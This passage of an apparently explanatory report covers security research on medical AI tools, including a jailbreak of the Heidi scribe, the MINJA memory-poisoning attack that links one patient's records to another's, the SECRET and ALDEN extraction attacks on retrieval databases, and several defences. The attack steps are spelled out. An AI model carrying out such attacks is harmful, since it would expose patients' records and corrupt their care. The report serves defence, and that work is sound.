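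Disclosure went better with Heidi than with Doctronic, though it started badly. Mindgard contacted Heidi on 19 February and was told that the company did not engage with unsolicited vulnerability reports, but Heidi's security team asked for the details later that day. Mindgard sent them on 23 February. Heidi replied that its new guardrails already blocked the attack, and it gave Mindgard a test system. On 1 March, Mindgard confirmed that the reported problems were fixed, although retesting the same attack can't show that a different one would fail. Mindgard published its findings on 18 March.

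Seb Welsh, Heidi's head of security, called Mindgard's post an overclaim, Green reports in *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise*. Welsh said that the company had found and fixed the problem before Mindgard contacted it, and that a user would have to deliberately manipulate their own session and then act on the output. Sonny Taite of Health New Zealand, the public health service, called it a minor issue confined to an isolated test session, with no connection to the service's systems and no risk to patient information. He also said the test had shown that the safeguards worked. The isolation between the session and the hospital systems did work, but the written rule against diagnosis failed.

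### No access to other patients' records

Mindgard warned of privacy risks, but its session contained no real patient's data that could leak. The system prompt that Mindgard published has empty fields for the patient's details, the transcript and the clinical note, and its activity log lists no recordings or documents. The AI's explanation of how to steal a patient's identity was general text that a model can produce without seeing any patient's data.

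New instructions can change what a model writes, but they don't give the software permission to open another chart. The model can reveal only what the software has put in its prompt, what its tools can fetch, or what it learned in training. If the software loads only one patient's consultation, a model that follows every instruction from an attacker still can't reveal the next patient's. But if the model had a tool that could search every chart, and only a written rule limited which ones it opened, an attacker who got past the rule could reach other patients' data. Mindgard did not show that Heidi had such a tool.

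Mindgard typed its instructions as the user, so its test does not show whether someone other than the clinician could manipulate the scribe, which is the more important question for medical records. Heidi's prompt has places for the visit transcript and earlier clinical documents, alongside the company's rules. If a patient or an outside clinic planted an instruction in either, the clinician would be the victim, and Welsh's point about users who manipulate their own sessions would not apply.

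### From scribe to agent

Heidi has expanded quickly since the test. In July, NHS England Midlands chose Heidi as its sole supplier of AI for clinical documentation (Robinson, 2026, *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care*). In September, the company announced US$340 million in new funding. According to Information Age's *Australia's Heidi plans GP AI agents, nears unicorn status* (2026), it will use the money to turn the scribe into an agent that suggests clinical decisions and acts under supervision.

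The first version, Heidi II, came out days later. Heidi (2026) describes agents that can answer questions from the EHR, read and write appointments and clinical mail, and work through a whole patient list on a schedule. Clinicians can upload outside files for the agents to use, and the product has a memory. The company says clinical judgement stays with the clinician and its safety teams review features before and after release. The clinician or the organisation configures the approval controls, so protection may vary between practices.

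Much of the reassurance about the February test depended on the session being isolated from patients' records and hospital systems. A practice that connects Heidi II to its records and mail gives up some of that isolation. An injected instruction could then reach real charts, and data could be sent out through the mail connection. Before connecting it, a practice could plant a harmless instruction in an uploaded letter and check whether the agent follows it and whether anyone has to approve the result.

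## Record-querying agents that return the wrong patient's data

Heidi II can answer questions from a practice's records and has a memory. Several experiments have tested this combination in EHRAgent, a research system that writes database queries for clinicians and reuses its past work as examples. If everyone in a hospital shares those examples, someone who can only ask the agent questions may be able to make it look up the wrong patient when other people use it.

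### How EHRAgent answers a question

Clinicians who want something unusual from a hospital database often have to ask a data engineer to write the query. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *EHRAgent*, gave that job to a language model. It works like this:

1. The model receives the question along with descriptions of the database's tables, and writes notes on where to look. For a question about aspirin, the notes would point to the prescriptions table.
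2. The software searches the memory for the four past questions most similar to the new one, and adds them to the prompt with the code that answered them.
3. The model writes a short Python program to find the answer.
4. The software runs the program. If it fails, the model gets the error message and revises the program, for up to ten rounds.
5. If the program succeeds, the software stores the case as an example for later questions.

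Shi and colleagues tested the agent with GPT-4 on research collections of hospital records. On questions about MIMIC-III, which covers 46,000 patients in 26 tables, it answered 59% correctly with the memory and 52% without it. For another 27% of questions, the full agent wrote a program that ran but gave a wrong answer. The agent is often wrong even when nobody is attacking it, and a program that runs is weak evidence that its answer is right.

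### One user's example in another user's prompt

A language model tends to imitate the examples in its prompt, so a stored example can steer the next answer much as an instruction would. *EHRAgent*'s memory grows through ordinary use, and *SMSR* (2026) points out that an attacker can therefore add to it by using the agent. When all users share one memory, anything one of them adds may appear in another's prompt.

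A record-querying agent can return the wrong data even when every user means well. In one test in *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a user asked EHRAgent for the five most frequent lab tests and told it to count microbiology cultures as well, because the list was for a dashboard. That instruction was reasonable for the dashboard, but a later user who asked for the five most frequent lab tests without mentioning cultures also got a list that included them.

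Conventions like this one changed later answers in 59.6% of runs on MIMIC-III and 70.7% on eICU, a collection from intensive care units. The researchers picked conventions that would cause errors and paired them with related questions, so these rates don't estimate how often the problem would occur in a hospital. On eICU, 98% of the failures were wrong answers and 2% were missing answers, so users would usually have had no warning. The researchers also had a model remove personal conventions from each example before storage. The rates fell only to 41% on MIMIC-III and 33% on eICU, because the model cleaned the examples' text but left the conventions in their code.

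### How MINJA plants a false link between patients

In March 2025, Dong, Xu and colleagues showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that an attacker could exploit the same weakness on purpose. In their attack, called MINJA, the attacker is an ordinary user who can't edit the memory or change anyone else's questions, but the attack requires that all users share a memory.

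The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a false claim that A's data is now under patient B's number. The model repeats the claim in its notes and writes code that searches for B, and the software stores the question, notes and code as a case. The attacker then repeats the question, cutting more of the claim each time. The prompt now includes the earlier cases as examples, so the model fills in the missing part. The final stored case pairs an ordinary question about A with notes and code for B.

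As with Doctronic's stored note, a direct injection has become an indirect one. The note affected only one account, but these examples can affect anyone who asks about A.

In the experiment, the software kept every case, right or wrong, because Dong and colleagues assumed that users could not judge the answers. Shi and colleagues' design keeps only successful cases, but a hospital would need some way to recognise success, since a program that looks up the wrong patient still runs without errors.

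Dong and colleagues report three measures:

- The **injection success rate** is the number of false examples stored, divided by the number of attack queries.
- The **attack success rate** is the share of later test questions for which the agent's reasoning follows the false link.
- The **utility drop** is the change in accuracy on unrelated questions after the attack. A negative number means that the agent got worse.

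For each dataset, they tried nine pairs, with 15 attack queries and 30 test questions per pair. The agent ran on GPT-4.

| Dataset | What the attack swapped | Injection success rate | Attack success rate | Utility drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | One patient's number for another's | 95.6% | 57.0% | −0.7 points |
| eICU | One drug for another | 98.5% | 90.0% | 0.0 points |

The 90% figure comes from the eICU attacks, which did not swap patients. In one of them, a question about phenylephrine, which raises blood pressure, led the agent to look up metoprolol, which lowers it. The rate for swapping patients was 57%, ranging from 43% to 77% across pairs of patients. This rate counts every answer whose reasoning contained the false link, even if the program then found no data, so the share of questions that returned another patient's records may have been lower.

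Because utility dropped only slightly, staff who asked about other patients would probably have noticed nothing. The measurement is crude for any single patient pair, though, because one extra mistake in 30 questions changes the score by 3.3 points. Results for individual pairs ranged from 10 points worse to 6.7 points better.

### A request for patient A that returns patient B's prescriptions

Suppose a doctor wants to give patient A co-trimoxazole, an antibiotic, for a urinary infection. A takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and the combination can cause dangerous bleeding. Earlier that week, another user of the hospital's agent planted examples that link A's number to that of patient B, who takes medicines for HIV.

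1. The doctor asks the agent for A's current prescriptions.
2. The software retrieves the four most similar past questions. Three of them are the attacker's questions about A, with notes and code that point to B.
3. The model imitates these examples and writes a program that searches the prescriptions table for B's number.
4. The program runs without an error and returns B's medicines.
5. The doctor gets a plausible list with no warfarin on it, and prescribes the antibiotic.

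A may now bleed. The doctor may also write in A's chart that A has HIV, which would mislead the next doctor too. The agent has also shown B's health data to someone who is not treating B. One wrong number in a program both harms A's care and discloses B's data, whereas the referral-letter example took two planted sentences, one to hide the apixaban and one to send out the patient's history.

How much privacy B loses depends on what appears on the screen. If the doctor sees only a list of drugs, she will think they are A's, and perhaps nobody will connect them with B until an investigation. If the answer includes the model's notes, she may learn that B has HIV. The breach would be worse if A had made the request through a patient portal, because a member of the public would then have B's prescriptions.

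The attacker may not learn anything new, because anyone who could use EHRAgent in the experiment could ask about B directly. If a hospital checked permissions only against the patient named in the question, an employee with access to A's chart could steal B's records by planting the link and asking about A. Dong and colleagues did not test a system with such checks.

### Competition from legitimate memories

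Like a poisoned guideline, a planted example has to compete with legitimate ones for a place in the prompt. Dong and colleagues varied the number of legitimate questions in the memory, using three of their patient pairs. The attack success rate was 68.9% with 25 legitimate questions, 61.1% with 50, 44.4% with 75 and 31.1% with 100. The drug swaps on eICU were hardly affected, and still succeeded 88.9% of the time with 100 legitimate questions.

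Dong and colleagues suggest that patient swaps suffered more because the questions in MIMIC-III are short and use similar wording for different patients. The original EHRAgent measures similarity by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another, which makes the effect easy to see. Suppose a doctor asks "What does patient 1001 take?" and the memory contains these two questions:

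| Stored question | Who asked it | Changes needed |
|---|---|---|
| What does patient 1002 take? | A legitimate user | 1 |
| What does patient 1001 weigh? | The attacker | 5 |

The legitimate question ranks first, even though it is about a different patient. Its code is also a good example for the agent to follow, because it searches for the patient named in the question.

In January 2026, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues examined this competition more closely in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. They tried to make an agent answer one question, about the length of a patient's last stay in intensive care, with another patient's data. They tested 50 wordings of the false claim on two small models. The memory began empty in some runs and with six legitimate examples in others, two of them about the targeted patient.

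| Memory before the attack | Examples retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six legitimate examples | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| Six legitimate examples | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six legitimate examples | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six examples defeated nearly all the attacks when the software retrieved three. The two about the right patient probably helped most, though the team did not test them separately. Retrieval can't be the whole explanation for Llama, because Sunil and colleagues report that the model still used the correct patient number even though the false examples got through about 99% of the time.

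Retrieving more examples helped the attacker, but the last row is an extreme case. The attacker planted four examples in these runs, so the memory as described held ten, and the software retrieved them all. The planted examples therefore did not have to compete with the six good ones to be retrieved. GPT-4o-mini followed the false link 38% of the time when given all ten.

A hospital might well have its agent store and retrieve more information to improve it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of memory poisoning, found that doing so improves performance on long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

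Sunil and colleagues are too optimistic in arguing that attacks would be much harder in a real hospital, whose systems hold millions of records. Patient A is protected by a good supply of legitimate examples in the agent's memory that closely resemble the next question about A, and records in the hospital's database are not such examples. The memory will hold few, if any, examples that mention a newly admitted patient by number.

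### Trust scores

Sunil and colleagues also built a defence that gives each new example a trust score from 0 to 1 and stores the example only if its final score is high enough. A second copy of the model judges whether the code is safe and relevant to the question. The software then adjusts the score using checks that can include comparing the answer with the correct one in the dataset, running the code again in isolation, and looking for dangerous commands or phrases that redirect one patient's number to another's.

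The score falls as the example ages. When a new question arrives, the software ignores examples that score below a threshold and ranks the rest by similarity and trust. If an example starts at 0.8 and loses 10% of its score each month, its score after five months is about 0.47 (0.8 × 0.9⁵), so a threshold of 0.5 would exclude it.

This ageing could backfire because, as Dong and colleagues note, an attacker can plant an example just before the victim asks a question. The false example would then be the newest in the memory, while the legitimate ones would have lost some of their trust. The comparison with the correct answer is also unrealistic outside a research dataset, since a hospital that already had the answer would not need to ask the agent.

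The team sent 101 attack queries through the system twice, with the same default settings but different models. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence was far too strict. It rejected all 23 examples that reached it, including harmless ones, giving them scores between 0 and 0.4. This kept the memory safe by leaving it empty, so the agent would have lost any benefit from having one.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the defence was far too lenient. It accepted 82 of 151 examples, and 54 of the 82 were poisoned. All 82 had a perfect score of 1.0, so the check at retrieval would not have removed any of them.

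Changing the threshold would not have solved either problem. In the Gemini run, every example scored either 1.0 or at most 0.4. Any threshold between those values would have accepted the same 82 examples, and no threshold could have separated the 54 poisoned ones from the 28 harmless ones. To store any examples from the GPT-4o-mini run, a hospital would have had to accept ones that the guard rated 0.4 or lower. The scores mostly reflected the guard's confidence, which a well-worded false claim could raise.

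A simpler approach is to have a model inspect each query for signs of an attack. In Dong and colleagues' test on MIMIC-III, GPT-4o detected 131 of 135 attack queries when its instructions described the trick. With only a general instruction to flag anything risky, it detected 123, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries. Staff would soon ignore a warning that appeared on two-thirds of ordinary questions. The more specific instruction works only if the defender knows what the attack looks like, and with it the model detected none of the attacks on the study's two non-medical agents.

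The *MAFIA* attack (Chen, Gao and colleagues, August 2026) evaded an auditor that inspected memories one at a time, even when the memory held thousands of legitimate examples. More generally, *MemPoison* (2026) found that stored records can each look plausible but cause harm when the software retrieves several together. A hospital should therefore not rely on a model to recognise every bad example.

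### Separate memories for each user

MINJA depends on users sharing a memory. If each user has a separate one, the attacker can still plant false examples, but only the attacker will retrieve them. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests with synthetic users in which splitting the store, filtering by owner, and checking who owned the results each stopped one user's entries from reaching another.

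The software has to enforce the separation, though. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a service that was supposed to keep groups of agents apart, and about 44% of searches from outside a group found the group's entry. An agent could also open another group's entry directly if it had the entry's identifier. After the developers fixed this second fault, all 36 attempts to open entries this way failed.

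Labels in the prompt are a weaker form of separation. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), the software labelled each preference with its owner and told the model to prioritize the current user's preferences. Models still sometimes applied another person's preference, such as one for business-class flights.

Separate memories also protect users' queries. In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025), 30 prompts extracted 50 private queries from other users out of an EHRAgent memory of 200 records.

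With separate memories, the agent can't use one clinician's past questions to help the next, which is why Sunil and colleagues consider sharing necessary. In Shi and colleagues' test, the whole memory added about seven percentage points on MIMIC-III, which gives a rough idea of the possible loss. Separate memories would probably reduce performance by less than that, because each clinician would still build up examples, only more slowly.

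A small private memory may also be easier to poison. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker could take over a colleague's account. A new doctor's memory would be nearly empty, and in Sunil and colleagues' tests the attack worked best when the memory was nearly empty.

A hospital could instead share examples of how to search the database and keep everything about particular patients private. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) says that sharing is safe only if private content never reaches a part of the memory that other users can read. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang and colleagues suggest tagging each example with its user, task and scope. Software could also replace every patient number with a blank before it stores an example. This should make the examples little less useful, because a program that finds one patient's prescriptions works just as well for another. The software would have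 to replace the numbers in the notes and the code as well as in the question. It would also need to discard any example that links two patients, because such an example has no legitimate use as a lesson in searching.

### Fixed patient identifiers

The most direct defence against a patient swap is to stop the model from choosing the patient. When a doctor opens A's chart, the hospital's software already has A's number, so it can attach that number to every database request and refuse any program that requests another. Like other limits on an agent's tools, this works even if the model acts on the false claim. In the example, the search for B would fail, and the doctor would get an error instead of B's prescriptions.

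The false claim is plausible because patients do sometimes end up with two numbers, and hospitals merge the records when they notice. The agent should look up any such merger in the hospital's patient index, which no one can change by asking the agent a question. Sunil and colleagues similarly suggest that software check any redirection against a fixed database before storing it. None of the experiments on EHRAgent tested a fixed identifier, and Chen and colleagues also leave access controls to future work.

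Confining an agent to one chart would interfere little with questions about a single patient but a lot with research. Shi and colleagues want EHRAgent to help select groups of patients and recruit for trials, and an agent that can read only one chart can't do either. A hospital could provide a second tool for those questions that returns only totals. Comparing a mother's chart with her baby's would need an explicit exception.

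A fixed identifier also does not prevent the drug swaps, which succeeded far more often than the patient swaps, because an agent can still search the right chart for the wrong drug. To catch that, the software could show the doctor the drug name it searched for, along with the patient's name and date of birth from the records it found. This would be easy to add and would also expose some ordinary errors, but it works only if the doctor reads it.

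### From the research agent to hospital products

Hospitals want agents that can query patient records, as EHRAgent does. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* describes other agents that turn clinicians' requests into database queries, and *MedAssist*, a medical assistant, uses EHRAgent to search internal records. One agent in the survey declines to answer when it is unsure, which might prevent some ordinary errors. But Gemini's perfect scores for poisoned examples suggest that confidence is a poor defence against this attack.

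The experiments gave the agent much broader access to records than a hospital product should. EHRAgent can search whole tables covering every patient, and the tests had no logins or permissions for individual charts. Many hospital products work through FHIR, which lets software limit a connection to the patient whose chart is open. The models in Dong's and Sunil's tests are also old.

The biggest uncertainty is whether hospital products share memories between users. Dong and colleagues call shared memory common and cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example. That setting lets OpenAI train models on a user's content, but it does not put one person's saved memories into another person's chat. Their other examples are mostly research agents. The 57% success rate is therefore weak evidence about a chart assistant that keeps a separate memory for each clinician and can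 open only one patient's record.

It is more relevant to the tools that analysts and researchers use to search a hospital's entire database. Those tools need access to many patients' records at once, and their users have good reason to share queries that work.

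## Extracting patient text from a searchable database

In the EHRAgent attack, a doctor received another patient's prescriptions without asking for them. A user can also deliberately collect other people's data. A RAG system copies the passages it finds into the model's prompt, so anyone who gets the model to repeat its prompt can read those passages word for word. This is direct injection, and the attacker doesn't need to plant anything in the record.

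### A query with two parts

In *RAG Security and Privacy*, Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025) write the attacker's query as q = qᵢ + q꜀. The first part, qᵢ, mentions a medical topic, such as kidney transplants, so that the search retrieves passages about it. The second part, q꜀, is an instruction to the model to reproduce whatever the search retrieves. The attacker can reuse q꜀ and change only the topic from one query to the next.

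They define verbatim leakage as follows. Let S be the sensitive text in the database and y the system's answer. The system has leaked if there is some s ∈ S such that s ⊆ y, which means that a piece of the sensitive text appears in the answer. Read literally, this would miss a copy with one changed comma, so experimenters usually allow small differences. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, count a document d as extracted from a response r if

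dist(d, φ(r)) ≤ τ

Here φ isolates the copied part of the response, and dist is the Levenshtein distance scaled from 0 (a perfect copy) to 1. With their τ of 0.1, a copy of a 1,000-character document counts if it differs from the original by at most about 100 characters.

In membership inference, the attacker already has a particular document, or knows about a particular person, and wants to find out whether the database contains that document or that person's records. In Arzanipour and colleagues' formal version, a coin toss decides whether a document is in the database, and the attacker sends a query, sees the answer and guesses. A blind guess is right half the time, so the system protects membership if no attacker can do noticeably better than that. A correct guess can do a lot of harm. If the database belongs to an HIV clinic, for example, confirming that a patient's record is in it effectively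 reveals their diagnosis. But He and colleagues point out that the attacker learns only about documents they thought to ask about, whereas extraction can reveal text they didn't know existed.

Arzanipour and colleagues suggest hiding whether a record is in the database by using differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the outcome. The probability of any set of outcomes with the record in the database may be at most e^ε times its probability without the record, plus a tiny δ. They would add random noise to the relevance scores before the software picks the top passages.

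Differential privacy doesn't work for a search that returns the records themselves. The probability of returning a particular record is zero if the record isn't in the database, so differential privacy requires that probability to be at most δ if the record is there. Such a search would almost never return any particular record, which would make it useless to a doctor asking about one patient. Adding noise to the search scores makes a passage's rank less predictable, but the model can still copy the passage whenever the search returns it.

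### From 89 passages to several hundred

Most medical experiments on extraction use HealthCareMagic, a public set of about 200,000 dialogues between patients and doctors, as a stand-in for a private database. *Privacy-Preserving RAG by Concealing Sensitive Information from External LLMs* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024 Shenglai Zeng and colleagues extracted 89 passages from HealthCareMagic with 250 prompts. Their attack is now mainly of historical interest. It combined a plain request to repeat the text with randomly chosen topics, so it often retrieved the same passages repeatedly. In tests by He and colleagues on systems whose instructions forbade disclosure, it extracted nothing from two of four models and at most 8% of the database from the other two.

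Their own attack, SECRET, improves both parts of the query. A language model keeps rewriting the command and scoring the results until the target complies, which took fewer than 16 queries on average in tests against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The search part starts with random text from a source such as Wikipedia. Once a query returns a real dialogue, SECRET blends that dialogue with other text to find similar ones. It goes back to random text when it stops finding anything new.

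He and colleagues put 1,000 HealthCareMagic dialogues in a database that returned ten per query. An attacker would therefore need at least 100 queries to retrieve them all. The table gives the share of dialogues extracted from systems that had been told not to disclose them.

| Model | SECRET, 100 queries | SECRET, 300 queries | Best earlier attack, 300 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.9% | 34.0% | 0.0% |
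| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.7% | 48.1% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28.8% | 45.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.7% | 49.4% | 17.8% |

Without the instruction, SECRET extracted 37% to 49% in 300 queries, and adding the instruction barely reduced that. The instruction did stop most of the earlier attacks. According to the paper's text, Claude refused nearly all of these earlier attacks even without the instruction, but the paper's table gives refusal rates of 0% to 45%, and one of the attacks extracted 11% of the dialogues.

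HealthCareMagic is public, so the models might have seen it in training. The researchers checked this by running SECRET on models with no database attached. It extracted nothing, so the text must have come from the search. All four models are now well out of date, and the rates may not hold for current ones.

Lyu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ALDEN*, describe an attack that estimates which topics a database covers from the text it has already extracted, then favours topics it has seldom tried. They sent 250 queries to a system that returned three passages each time. With no particular target, ALDEN extracted 594 different passages from a system running Llama 2 7B, 649 with Qwen2-72B and 688 with ChatGPT-4. The 2024 attack, repeated under the same conditions, got 125, 180 and 201. Since 250 searches can return at most 750 passages, the ChatGPT-4 result is 92% of the maximum. (The paper's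 totals including repeats go as high as 1,714, which is possible only if some passages counted more than once per search.)

A second test used ALDEN to search for identifying details such as phone numbers and email addresses. Between 62% and 92% of its queries extracted at least one, compared with 7% to 17% for the 2024 attack.

SECRET extracted about half of its database. ALDEN probably extracted a far smaller share, since its 688 passages would be less than 1% of HealthCareMagic if the whole dataset was in the index. But ALDEN extracted more text with fewer queries. A percentage from a small test database is therefore a poor measure of the risk to a hospital with millions of notes, where an attacker might get only a tiny share and still expose hundreds of patients.

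### Why a similarity threshold helps only partly

A search tool normally returns its best matches even when they are poor. A developer can set a similarity threshold so the tool returns only passages close enough to the query. This should hinder an attacker who sends random text, because little in a medical database resembles it.

He and colleagues tried a range of thresholds. With one that filtered out about half of the relevant documents, SECRET still extracted 24.6% of the database, or about 246 dialogues, in the first 100 queries. Without a threshold, it had extracted 25% to 30% in the main tests, depending on the model. The filter would therefore have withheld half of the relevant material from ordinary users and prevented at most about a fifth of the leak. Stricter thresholds reduced the leak further, as they did in ALDEN's tests, but they also withhold more from ordinary users.

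The threshold checks how well a passage matches the query but not who sent it. An attacker who has extracted one real dialogue can write queries that match its neighbours very well.

Rewriting the passages before the model receives them has a different weakness, because the extracted text can still reveal what the passages said. In the same study, rephrasing cut SECRET's yield against GPT-4o mini from 28.8% to 21.6%, and summarising cut it to zero, but those figures count only near-exact copies. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical, the extracted text still scored 0.974 after rephrasing and 0.911 after summarising, so a summary can still disclose a patient's depression. Summarising also made the system's ordinary answers worse. A judge model rated answers based on the full passages as better about 80% of the time. ALDEN's developers found that summarising made little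 difference to their attack, probably because they counted leaks differently.

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-CT*, look for attacks in the pattern of search results. They assume that an ordinary question matches several records about equally well, while a query aimed at personal details matches one record much better than the rest. Their software converts the top similarity scores into probabilities pᵢ that add up to 1 and calculates two quantities:

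- The **entropy**, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, is highest when all the records match equally well.
- The **margin** is the gap between the best score and the second best.

It blocks queries that combine low entropy with a large margin. Suppose the top three scores are 0.62, 0.60 and 0.59 for one query and 0.90, 0.40 and 0.35 for another. The margin between the top two scores is 0.02 for the first query and 0.50 for the second. Entropy, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even, falls only from 1.00 to 0.97, so in this example the margin distinguishes the two queries much more clearly.

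On HealthCareMagic, four older attacks leaked at least one personal detail in 69% to 93% of queries to Llama 2 without a defence. RAG-CT reduced this rate to zero for two of the attacks and to at most 8% for the other two, across three models. But the strongest of the four still extracted 50 to 67 different passages with 100 prompts. A passage about someone's illness counts towards these rates only if it includes a detail such as a name or phone number.

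RAG-CT's assumption fits a hospital badly because a doctor who asks about one named patient wants the search to pick out one person's record, which RAG-CT treats as suspicious. The paper gives no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how many such questions RAG-CT would block. The tests also left out SECRET and ALDEN, which range over many topics and may look more like ordinary use.

### Dialogues, charts and a shared index

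HealthCareMagic is a rough substitute for hospital records. Each dialogue is complete in itself, so one stolen passage can contain a patient's whole story. A hospital chart spreads that story over many notes full of abbreviations and copied paragraphs, so a single passage may reveal little. But notes about the same patient resemble one another, which would help an attack like SECRET find the rest once it had the first. Hospital notes also contain names and record numbers that an attacker could search for directly.

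The test systems had no logins or usage limits. A hospital could notice one employee sending 300 strange queries in an afternoon, though an attacker might spread them over several weeks. An outsider could try to avoid logging in by planting the command in a referral letter, but would then need some way to get the text out of the system.

Systems differ most in whose records they can search. As in the Heidi test, an attacker can extract only what the software gives the model. If that is just the chart a doctor has open, the extracted text is something she could have read anyway. A system that searches an index of everyone's notes can reveal a stranger's medical history, unless the software enforces each user's permissions before the search.

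Some tools need a shared index, such as research tools like EHRAgent or a chatbot that answers health questions by drawing on earlier consultations. In those systems, permission to search also gives access to other people's records, which makes extraction much harder to prevent.

Researchers have put relatively little work into access control. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG systems and scored the proposed protections from 0 to 1. Access control to the database scored 0.65 for relevance but only 0.17 for maturity, and similarity thresholds and other choices of distance measure scored 0.22 for maturity. Most of the papers that try to protect the stored data remove personal details, and far fewer consider staff who can use the system but aren't authorized to see a particular record. The low maturity score for access control reflects the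 research literature, though, and hospitals already restrict who can open which chart. The search tool could apply the same rules.

### Identifying a patient without a name

Removing names before indexing makes a stolen passage less harmful, but the patient may still be identifiable. Suppose a hospital serves 200,000 people and a passage mentions a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 of them. About 20 people have the disease. If the passage also says the patient is a woman in her thirties, which describes about 1 person in 15, only one or two remain. A colleague who knows she has the disease could recognize her and learn about the rest of the passage, which might mention a suicide attempt.

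*MedPriv-Bench* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "contextual leakage" for answers that omit names and record numbers but reveal a combination of facts that could identify someone. This can happen without an attack. In the paper's example, the system answers a question about preparing for discharge by mentioning that the patient has suicidal thoughts and lives in a car with no refrigerator for injections. A more discreet answer recommends attention to emotional well-being and proper storage of medicines.

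To measure how often this happens, Guan and colleagues had a language model add invented sensitive facts to published case reports. The invented facts covered stigmatised behaviour, mental health, social circumstances, and details such as a prominent job or an unusual place of residence. Another model wrote a question that didn't ask about these facts but was easier to answer well with them. The benchmark has 2,938 items, and the team used 738 of them for testing.

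A small classifier checked whether each answer revealed any of the invented facts, and GPT-5-mini rated the answer's usefulness from 0 to 5. The paper's text refers to nine models, but its results table lists eight. The team tested each model with and without an instruction to protect privacy.

| Model | Answers with a leak, no instruction | Answers with a leak, privacy instruction | Usefulness with instruction |
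|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 70.2% | 54.6% | 4.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 61.4% | 4.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.4% | 93.2% | 4.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 4.63 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 85.5% | 85.6% | 4.48 |
| Llama3-70B | 86.3% | 74.1% | 4.06 |
| Med42-v2-70B (medical) | 89.2% | 83.6% | 4.60 |
| Med42-v2-8B (medical) | 85.5% | 81.3% | 3.71 |

The instruction worked best on the details most likely to single someone out, such as a prominent job. DeepSeek-V3.2 revealed 74% of those details without the instruction and 10% with it. Even with the instruction, it revealed 81% of the facts about mental health. A model can easily leave out an irrelevant job title, but depression is relevant to a question about whether the patient will keep taking a medicine.

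Two stronger measures changed the model's training or its output. Training Med42-v2-8B on discreet answers cut the share with a leak from 85.5% to 50.5% and made the answers more useful, although two repeats with different random seeds reduced it only to 60% and 63%. Randomly replacing some of the words as the model wrote them cut the share to 31.3% but lowered usefulness from 3.87 to 3.03, which is a poor trade-off for medical advice.

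Limiting the length of answers is the simplest measure and may be the best. When the team limited GPT-5-nano to 100 words, the share of answers with a leak fell from 54.6% to 14.8%, while usefulness fell only from 4.88 to 4.53. A short answer has less room for details that the question didn't require. Giving the model less of the record made much less difference. The team tried the word limit on only one model, and the classifier missed about 42% of the leaks that human reviewers found in that model's long answers, so the true benefit could be larger than measured.

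For most other models, the classifier overcounted leaks instead. In a sample of 350 answers from seven models, it found a leak in 64%, while the human reviewers found one in 47%. The rates in the table are therefore probably too high for most models, though 47% is still high.

The benchmark also doesn't test whether anyone could identify a patient from an answer. It counts every mention of a sensitive fact as a leak, whoever the reader is. But patients already know where they live, and a doctor planning a discharge needs to know that the patient has no refrigerator. The same answer would be a breach if a relative saw it on the patient's screen or an attacker extracted it from a log. The results are therefore better evidence of how readily models repeat sensitive facts than of how often they breach privacy. Case reports are also tidier than real charts, and Guan and colleagues warn that models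 might leak differently with hospital notes.

### A patient chatbot with an open back end

Madrid-García and Rujas (2026), in *When RAG Chatbots Expose Their Backend*, examined a real chatbot that answered patients' questions from a small library of medical documents. They did not name the chatbot or the disease it covered. They began with prompt injection, using Claude Opus 4.6 to devise and send messages meant to extract the chatbot's hidden instructions. The chatbot deflected most of these attempts.

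The attempts were unnecessary. The researchers found the hidden instructions in the Chrome browser's built-in developer tools, which display the data a website sends and receives. By following the addresses in that data, they could reach much more information without logging in.

| What a visitor could obtain | The fault |
|---|---|
| The hidden instructions, model settings and search settings | The website sent them through the visitor's browser with every question |
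| The internal address of the document database and its access key, which was empty | The same settings included them, and nobody had set a key |
| The full text of all eight documents in the library | The administrative functions required no login |
| The 1,000 most recent conversations | The conversation store required no login |
| Questions that earlier users had typed | A suggestion feature returned them as the visitor typed |

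These are ordinary web-security failures that could be exploited without prompt injection, so a model that resisted every hostile prompt would not have prevented any of them. Requiring a login for the data and keeping the settings on the server would have fixed most of them.

The searchable library was also the less sensitive part of the system. Its eight documents were patient-education materials and scientific articles, so an attack like SECRET would have exposed little about any patient. The more serious loss was the conversations, which covered several months and included patients' questions, the chatbot's replies and the times. They had no direct identifiers, but a question can identify its writer just as a passage from a chart can identify a patient, especially if it mentions a rare disease and a pregnancy. The chatbot's published description had told users that it did not store chat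 histories.

Madrid-García and Rujas falsely told Claude that they had built the chatbot, and it refused none of their requests, including one for code to download the exposed conversations. An attacker could get similar help. The developers took the chatbot offline after receiving the report in April 2026. This single case doesn't show how common such flaws are. A competent web developer with a browser could check a clinic's chatbot for the same faults before launch, and the clinic should have this done before paying for a test of the model's resistance to injection.

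## The "personal doctor" chatbot that sent out test results

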